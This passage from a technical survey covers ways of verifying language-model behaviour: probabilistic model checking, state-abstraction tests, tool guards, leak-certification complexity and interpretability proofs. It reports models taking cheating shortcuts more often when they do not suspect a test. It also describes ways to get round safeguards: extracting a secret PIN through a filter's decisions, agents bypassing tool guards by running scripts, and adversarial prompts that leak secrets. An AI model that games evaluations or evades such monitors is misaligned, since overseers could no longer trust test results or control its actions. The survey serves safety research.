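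The pipeline can also find the most probable violation with a route-planning algorithm. If the length of each move is the negative logarithm of its probability, the shortest path to a violation is the most probable one. This search produced the plan that started with grinding.

### Results for 7,840 machine parts

The planner is a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Six features, such as geometry and surface finish, describe each part, which allows only 7,840 combinations. Spieker and colleagues tested eight versions of the planner, trained on between 1% and 70% of the parts. They built a chain for every part in each version's test set, 37,554 chains in all, and ran 262,878 checks on them.

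| Share of parts used in training | Test plans correct | Average states per chain | Average probability dropped | Parts certified as at least 90% likely to get a correctly ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 86.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 16 | 7.9% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 5.1% | 97.1% |
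| 50% | 100% | 16 | 3.2% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 2.6% | 100% |

The last column uses the lower end of each interval, so the true shares are at least this high. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish the last five versions, but their certified share rises from 58% to 100%. A low share doesn't prove that a version plans badly. From 10% of the training data onward, the chains contain no misordered plans, so the whole shortfall comes from probability the pipeline dropped or, in principle, from malformed outputs.

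The same caution applies to temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over the tokens as it rises. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the parts, the certified share was at least 97% at temperatures up to 1 and fell sharply at 1.3. At higher temperatures, more tokens fall below the threshold, so the chain leaves out more of the model's behavior, whether or not the plans get worse.

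Refinement helped only moderately. The researchers tried it on 50 parts per version, reopening five branches in each of five rounds. The median dropped probability fell from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% version, from 2.7% to 2.1% for the 70% version, and from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% still left about 1.9% unresolved in the 70% version, because the model spreads this probability over many very unlikely alternatives.

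An engineer could get a tighter limit by sampling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, to repeated outputs from one prompt. If none of n independent outputs violates the rule, the interval runs from 0 to

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 outputs and 99% confidence, the upper end is 0.53%, well below the planner's 2.6%. But the sampling limit can be wrong in up to 1% of cases, whereas the limit from the chain is certain.

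The chain is also better than sampling for proving that rare violations exist. A sample with no violations gives a lower bound of zero. Even a chain that covers only part of the model's outputs gives a positive lower bound once it includes one violating path, however the search found that path. Nazeri and colleagues use this to look for harmful answers, steering the search along a direction in the model's activations that they associate with harmful text. If they choose the direction badly, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower bound remains correct.

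### A molecule generator, and the distance to an assistant

Spieker and colleagues also checked a model with 87 million parameters that generates molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The model's vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens. The chains for 200 short prompts averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397. Building a chain took eight minutes on average, and checking it took 43 seconds.

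A chemistry program checked which strings described possible molecules. For 110 prompts, the chain contained no valid molecules. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 24.8% and valid molecules had 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability on complete strings was on invalid ones.

These figures describe only the outputs that the pipeline kept. For the 90 prompts, the other 75.2% of the probability ended in sinks, so the average chance of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%. The model may still produce valid molecules for the 110 prompts whose chains contain none.

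A general assistant is much harder to check than either model. Its vocabulary can have more than 200,000 tokens, nobody can list all its prompts, and its answers are often far longer than 20 tokens. If three continuations pass the threshold at every step, an output of 20 tokens has about 3.5 billion paths. If the chain drops 1% of the remaining probability at every step, it has lost 18% after 20 tokens and 87% after 200. Spieker and colleagues have not tested much longer outputs or other architectures. Each chain also covers only one prompt, so its interval doesn't apply to any other.

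### Short outputs from larger models

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, had already used this approach on models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. At each step, their program selects tokens from most to least likely until the total probability reaches a chosen threshold or the number of tokens reaches a limit. It sends the rest to a terminal state.

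One test measured how likely a model is to use gendered words after "The player won because". The chain for five tokens from Mistral, with a share of 80% and a limit of 15 tokens per step, had about 255,000 states. Building it took over six hours, and checking it took about seven more. The probability of text that leaned male was 3.65%.

That figure is exact for the restricted process but only a lower bound for Mistral. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 33% of the total, and the limit on the number of tokens can reduce that further. The true probability could therefore be many times higher. In one comparison, for two tokens from Gemma 2B, keeping far more tokens per step increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but raised the result only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

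The results also depended on the exact prompt. Gross and colleagues found a much higher probability of male-leaning text when they replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ" than when they replaced it with "contestant" or "jock". For Gemma 7B, the probability after "The player won because" was zero, but the model produced no useful text for that prompt, so this is not evidence that it is unbiased.

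In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both ends of the interval for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no method that expands one text at a time can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer model runs.

The tests covered responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens and looked for private email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. Many prompts came with instructions designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if the model's probability of violating the rule was above 10%, and safe otherwise. On toxicity, Llama 3.3 70B was risky on 279 of 300 prompts and safe on one. The interval around the probability was too wide to classify the other 20. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142, which left 104 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

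These experiments show that this kind of check can work on a large model if its responses are short. But "safe" here allows a 10% chance of a violation, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that the search space grows very quickly as responses get longer.

They also found a problem with using a model's written reasoning as a surrogate for its answer. They sampled chains of thought from two reasoning models and calculated bounds for the answers that followed. Among chains that contained a secure code draft, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to answers certified risky. An engineer who checked only the reasoning would miss these cases.

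### Testing whether a model has the right states

When no bound is available, engineers have to measure agreement by testing. The simplest test checks whether the surrogate allows the model's next token. This test can be misleading, as in the earlier Connect-4 example, where a machine that stores nothing about the board still passes almost every time.

The mail rule that requires one approval per message has the same problem. The agent may send one message after either prefix, "approve" or "approve, approve", but it may send two in a row only after two approvals. A test that checks only the next action therefore can't reveal that a model treats the two prefixes alike.

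Vafa and colleagues designed two tests based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem to detect such errors:

- The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state of the true automaton. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one prefix and check whether the model also allows them after the other. A single disagreement counts as a failure.
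- The distinction test uses two prefixes that lead to different states. It looks for the shortest continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as distinguishing the prefixes. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

A model that merges distinct states has low recall, and one that splits a single state into several fails the compression test. Because language models give almost every token some probability, a token counted as allowed only if its probability was above 1%.

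In 2024 they applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the true automaton has about 21 million states. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
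|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Taxi, routes with simulated traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The random-walk model passed the compression test every time when the continuations were one step long, but only half the time when they were longer. A street map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

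A surrogate based on the real street map would therefore make wrong predictions about these models, because it merges any two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, while the models often continue those routes differently. The consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, the shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time. The rate fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes every time with 10% of its turns replaced.

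Larger language models had similar problems with logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time.

### Later results on chess

The 1% threshold is a weakness of these tests. If a token has a probability of 1.1% after one prefix and 0.9% after another, the model fails the compression test even though its behavior is almost identical. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticize this dependence on a threshold and use a different test. An opponent plays only legal chess moves and tries to make the model answer with an illegal one. The model always plays its most probable move, so the test needs no threshold.

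None of the 24 models trained on random or real chess games always followed the rules, although those with the most training data chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of test positions. The strongest opponent picked whichever move led the model to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on ten million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts.

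A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable. After openings from its training data, the same opponent succeeded in just under 40% of games, but after 60 random legal moves it succeeded in 86%. Even a random opponent's success rate rose from 11% to 50%. The model had mostly learned to stay in familiar positions, and a test based on ordinary games would also keep it there.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes, small classifiers that decode the position of the pieces from a model's activations. An opponent that tried to confuse the probes led the models trained on the most data into illegal moves, but the decoded positions usually showed that these moves were illegal. So a surrogate whose states come from such a probe can track the board correctly and still mispredict the model's move. This is a reason to compare a surrogate with the model's outputs even when its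 states match the activations well.

### From tests to actual use

A surrogate can agree with a model on every recorded test and still be wrong in use, because users give the model inputs that differ from the tests. In the faulty mail agent example at the beginning, 10% of requests timed out and the chance of a violation was 0.22%. If half the requests time out during a holiday, the chance rises to about 2%, although the agent has not changed. An engineer who builds the chain from logs of a normal week would miss this increase.

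One solution is to treat the timeout rate as unknown and calculate the risk for a range of values. For this agent, the risk rises with the timeout rate, so if at most half the requests can time out, it is enough to calculate the risk at a rate of one half.

More generally, if no input is more than c times as common in use as in tests, a violation is at most c times as likely in use. For c = 10, a violation rate of 0.1% in tests means a rate of at most 1% in use. But this bound requires a reliable estimate of c, and no finite c exists if an attacker chooses inputs that never occurred in the tests.

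Statistical guarantees over many prompts have the same limitation. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from combinations of requests for email addresses and adversarial instructions. For each of the five models, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of all such combinations were risky. This conclusion covers prompts they never ran, but only those from the same collection, and ordinary users may write very different ones.

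Models can also act differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which this suspicion shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark.

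A surrogate built only from runs with that statement would underestimate the shortcuts in the other runs by a factor of almost five, and more runs of the same kind would not correct the error. Logs from actual use would be better evidence, but they don't exist before a model is released, and a new version may behave differently from the one that produced them.

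## Verifying a behavior that has no compact surrogate

A large state count rules out only one method, which is to list the states of a finite machine and search through them. Other methods can still give a guarantee, but each covers something different:

| Option | What it can guarantee | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with registers, counters or a stack | A system described as such a machine never breaks the rule | Some questions become undecidable, and nobody can describe a large language model this way |
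| Guard that checks every action or output | Nothing forbidden gets past the guard, whatever the model does | The guard misses whatever bypasses it, and the agent may complete fewer tasks |
| Restricted architecture | The model obeys the rule on every prompt in a stated set | The restrictions exclude today's language models |
| Model built from a readable program | The program is correct on inputs of every length | Someone has to write or find the program |
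| Proof from the model's weights | A minimum accuracy or a maximum error | The bounds become useless for large models |

### Registers

A finite automaton needs at least 2^128 states to check that a model never prints the user's key, because it has to store the key in its state. In addition to a finite set of states, a register automaton has a fixed number of registers, each holding one value from an infinite set. It can use these values only to test whether a new value equals a stored one.

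A machine with one register and three states can check whether the output contains the key. When the key arrives, the machine stores it in the register and moves from "no key" to "key stored". It then compares each output value with the stored key and moves to "violated" if they match. *Bounded Synthesis of Register Transducers* (2018) gives a similar example, in which every grant must carry the value that came with the request.

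This works only if the key arrives as a single value. A language model prints the key in pieces, so another program first has to turn the output into values, for example by passing on every run of 128 consecutive binary digits.

Since the machine tests only for equality, replacing one key with another throughout a run changes nothing, and a checker doesn't have to try every key. At each step, it considers just two cases, depending on whether the printed value equals the stored one. More registers add more cases, but the number remains finite. A program can therefore always decide whether such a machine can reach a violation.

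Suppose an agent must never use the same confirmation code twice. Demri and Lazić point out in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* that no register automaton that reads the record once from left to right accepts exactly the records without repeated values, even if it can guess. But an automaton with one register can accept the records that break the rule. It guesses which code will recur, stores it and waits for it to appear again. An engineer should therefore describe the violations and search for a run of the system that contains one.

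It is undecidable whether a register automaton that can guess accepts every possible record. For rules written in temporal logic, Demri and Lazić show that it is decidable whether any finite record satisfies a rule if the rule uses one register and only operators that look forward, though the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Adding a second register or operators that look back makes the question undecidable. According to *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024), even emptiness is undecidable for register automata that can move back and forth over the record.

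### Counters and stacks

A monitor can check the rule that each message needs its own approval with one counter. It adds 1 for every approval, subtracts 1 for every message, and reports a violation if the count falls below zero.

The count of unused approvals has no upper limit, but a checker doesn't need to list its values. If the program around the agent is a finite graph of actions, the engineer can give each approval a length of +1, each message −1 and every other action 0, then run a standard shortest-path algorithm. The program can break the rule if and only if some path from the start has a negative total. For example, a loop with one approval and two messages has a total of −1. Even if the agent enters the loop with 50 unused approvals, it breaks the rule by the 51st round.

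A machine with two counters that it can test for zero can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can always decide whether it reaches a violation. Demri and Lazić describe machines with faulty counters, which may increase by mistake at any time. An algorithm can decide whether these machines reach a violation on finite records. A faulty machine over-approximates the exact one because it can do everything the exact one can, and possibly more. If the faulty machine never reaches a violation, neither does the exact one.

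To track delegation to any depth, the monitor needs a stack, where it puts each delegated task on top and removes it when the matching report arrives. If the agent's program is a finite graph, a checker can search for violations in polynomial time. Whether a stack machine accepts every record is again undecidable in general. *Bidimensional linear recursive sequences and universality of unambiguous register automata* (2021) notes that this question can be decided in polynomial time for deterministic context-free grammars, which correspond to stack machines that never guess.

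These methods can verify the program around a language model, but the model itself still has no such description.

### Guards at the tool boundary

A guard sits between the agent and its tools. It runs a monitor on the record of calls and blocks any call that would break the rule, so the record stays compliant no matter which model proposes the calls. Because the guard handles one run at a time, it can keep the key or the number of approvals in ordinary memory.

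The same idea works for text. Feng and Stiller's *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* describes a filter that replaces any response its judge counts as a leak with a fixed safe response. For every prompt, the filtered system produces only outputs the judge accepts. The engineer has to supply the safe response and make sure nothing bypasses the filter.

But the filter's decisions can reveal the secret. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN, and a user asks the model to repeat a list of 5,000 possible PINs. If the filter replaces the answer, the PIN is on the list. By halving the remaining possibilities each time, the user can find the PIN with 14 requests, although no response contains it.

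A guard also misses actions that bypass the tool calls it checks. An agent that can run scripts, for example, may send mail without calling the "send" tool. The guard can require approval for a message, but it can't check whether the text is misleading. It also can't enforce rules that compare runs, because it monitors only one run at a time.

An agent can fail to complete its task safely even when a monitor blocks most of its unsafe actions. In a household-agent study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study of agents that carry out transactions, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The second result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication. They also found that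 the guarantees of existing monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

### Certifying that a model leaks nothing

An engineer could try to prove that no prompt makes a model leak, instead of filtering its outputs. Feng and Stiller study how hard this is when the prompt and output are limited in length.

The engineer can easily check whether a given prompt leaks the secret by running the model and applying the judge, but finding such a prompt is NP-complete. For any 3-SAT formula, one can build a small network that reads the prompt as a list of true and false values and prints the secret exactly when those values satisfy the formula. Finding a leaking prompt for this network therefore means solving the formula.

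Ruling out a leak means showing that no values satisfy the formula, which is a co-NP-complete problem. A leaking prompt is a short proof that a model is unsafe, but some safe models have no short proof of safety unless NP = co-NP, which most theorists doubt.

Sampling can make certification even harder. To decide whether the chance of a leak is below 50% for every prompt, a checker may have to add up the probabilities of exponentially many random choices for each prompt. If the only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities that the checker can compute efficiently, certification is in co-NP again.

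### Why one global attention head is manageable

Certification becomes easier for a restricted type of transformer. Its first layers use local attention, which sees only the last few tokens, and a single attention head then averages over the whole text. Suppose the model leaks if this weighted average is above 0.5. If position i has weight b_i and value v_i, the condition is

Σ b_i v_i / Σ b_i > 0.5

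The weights are positive, so multiplying by their sum turns this into

Σ b_i (v_i − 0.5) > 0

Each position now contributes a separate term, and the checker only has to find the largest possible total. Each term depends on the last few tokens because of the local layers. The checker builds a graph whose states record the position and those tokens, then finds the path with the highest total.

With two local layers that each see three tokens, a term depends on five tokens, so the state has to record the previous four. If there are only two possible tokens, that makes 16 states per position, or 16,000 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The checker repeats the search for each of the 32 possible endings of the prompt, because the last tokens determine the weights. This takes far less work than trying 2^1000 prompts, and it works because the model does have a compact finite abstraction.

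In general, the time is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and the number of tokens that affect each term grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, recording four tokens takes 6 × 10^18 states per position. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, no random choices, only two possible outputs and no further processing after the global head.

Feng and Stiller also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of tokens that affect each term. OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the bound may still be true but needs a different proof.

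### Why two global layers are not

The first of two global layers can compare distant tokens, and the second can add up the results. This is enough to encode MAX-CUT, the NP-complete problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that at least K links run between the groups.

In the proof, each point has one free token in the prompt, 0 or 1, which gives its group. For each link, the first layer computes two values whose sum is

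−0.3 / (3 + z) + 0.48 / (4 + z)

Here z is the sum of the two points' tokens. (The actual construction adds a tiny correction.) If both points are in the same group, z is 0 or 2 and the result is 0.020. If they are in different groups, z is 1 and the result is 0.021. The second layer combines these results for all links, and the model leaks if the total is high enough.

When three points that are all linked to each other are split into two groups, at most two links can run between the groups, for a total of 0.062. A model that leaks only when the total exceeds 0.0625 is therefore safe. For a large network, the checker can't work from left to right and forget earlier tokens, because any of them may matter for a later link. Certification is co-NP-complete even with one head per layer.

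The proof uses hand-built models, but ordinary transformers also have many global layers, so the efficient method doesn't apply to them.

### An audit of 4,096 prompts

To measure what testing misses, Feng and Stiller also trained versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorize made-up 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They then combined eight choices for each of four prompt features, such as the assigned role and the output format, which gave 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, the model revealed the secret on at least one prompt.

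An auditor using 256 random prompts would miss an expected 41% of the leaking combinations, mostly from the 13 that have at most seven leaking prompts. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it. If 256 random prompts produce no leak, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak.

A method that favored prompts similar to earlier successes found about 28% of all leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. But it missed every leak in about 43% of the combinations, because it had no successes to work from until it found a first leak.

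Even the complete check's result depended on how the researchers ran the model. One secret never leaked when they ran the 4,096 prompts one at a time, but it leaked on one prompt when they ran the same prompts in groups of eight. A separate automated search also extracted it using other prompts. A certificate of this kind covers only the stated prompts and one way of running the model.

### Models built from readable programs

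Another option is to start from a program that people can read and check. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP that can count. A C-RASP program can check the rule of one approval per message as the two-layer transformer described earlier does, by looking for any position where messages outnumber approvals. But C-RASP can't determine which of two recurring events happened last, so it can't handle approvals that people can withdraw.

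The researchers translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to the model checker Kind2. Each count becomes an integer variable. Kind2 reasons about formulas over these integers instead of listing their values, so it can prove a property for inputs of every length. The general problem is undecidable, and the checker sometimes finds no answer.

In one test, the search program had to find a smaller equivalent of a given C-RASP program. It succeeded within five minutes for 15 of 18 languages, and Kind2 proved each result equivalent to the original. For balanced brackets, a search based only on examples found a program that was 99.5% accurate. When Kind2 compared candidates with a correct program and returned counterexamples, the search found a program that was correct on every input.

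These proofs are about programs, not trained transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that C-RASP programs and fixed-precision transformers of the same depth recognize the same languages. Attention itself must be more precise, since the programs can count without limit. But the theorem doesn't identify the program that a given transformer has learned.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a small trained transformer as a large RASP program, then look for a small part of that program that is enough to reproduce the transformer's behavior. They often find a simple program for transformers that work on longer inputs than those in training, but it is still only a surrogate for the transformer.

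Transformer Programs are transformers with a restricted design that lets a tool convert them into readable Python code after training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) applies a formal verifier to such programs and shows that perfect accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee correctness. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but couldn't give the answer because "seven" was not among its possible outputs.

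Language models can now write the weights of other networks. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model turns a plain-language specification into a Python program that builds the network. The weights are small integers or short binary fractions, so verification takes little compute. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes projects that build a processor into the weights of an existing Qwen model. Even if such a processor is exact, someone still has to verify the programs it runs and the rest of the model.

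### Proofs from a model's weights

For an ordinary trained model, researchers can try to shorten a proof by working out how the model computes its answers, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 one-layer transformers that had learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

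There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined the weights. The models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most.

One of the shorter proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the attention head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than repeating the worst of them. Other proofs simplify the weights further and assume that everything they leave out has the worst possible effect.

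| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies two weight matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same, with cruder error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, but it leaves nearly 5% of the inputs (about 790,000) unproved. The proof may be acceptable for a claim about average accuracy, but it can't establish that a model never does something.

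A better explanation can improve the bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that its fuller account of how small networks combine permutations gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy than those based on earlier accounts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally explains a part that earlier explanations of modular addition left open.

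For deeper models, the main problem is how errors combine. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error ε_l after layer l by

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + τ_l

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can multiply an existing error, and τ_l is the new error that the layer adds. If each of 12 layers can double an existing error and adds 0.01, the final bound is about 41, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out. In experiments with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

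*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the difference between parts of GPT-2 and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. The bounds also hold when synonyms replace words in the input. In the first layer, the largest difference in any activation was typically below 1, about as much as the synonyms changed the model's own activations. The differences were much larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

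Training the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the certified difference by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the input. Someone using these features to detect dangerous requests could therefore miss a reworded request. The verifier also can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff estimate the possible inputs to each layer from examples.

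Other work certifies narrower claims. For example, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* how to prove that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same when the input changes slightly. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and circuits with provable guarantees are still limited to small models.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

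In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for high-stakes systems and that proofs should play a much larger role. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

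Verification doesn't necessarily require a compact surrogate for the language model. The model could write a plan or a small control program, and the verifier could check that instead. A guard would then reject any plan or program without a valid proof, however the model produced it.

The framework requires a model of the world, but the model need not be finite or exact. An over-approximation is enough if it includes everything that could happen. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to the symbols in such a model, and that nobody can model people or biology accurately enough to get strong guarantees about them.

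This objection is more serious for some rules than for others. For "no message without approval", the world model can be tiny because a complete record of the agent's calls contains every relevant fact. For "no message harms anyone", the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read. Making the world model broader reduces the risk of leaving something out, but if it includes harm as a possible result of every message, the verifier can never approve one.

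Engineers can also monitor the world model's assumptions while the system is running and stop the agent when one fails. This helps if the failure shows up before the damage is done, but not if, for example, the agent sends an email whose harm becomes apparent only after someone has read it.
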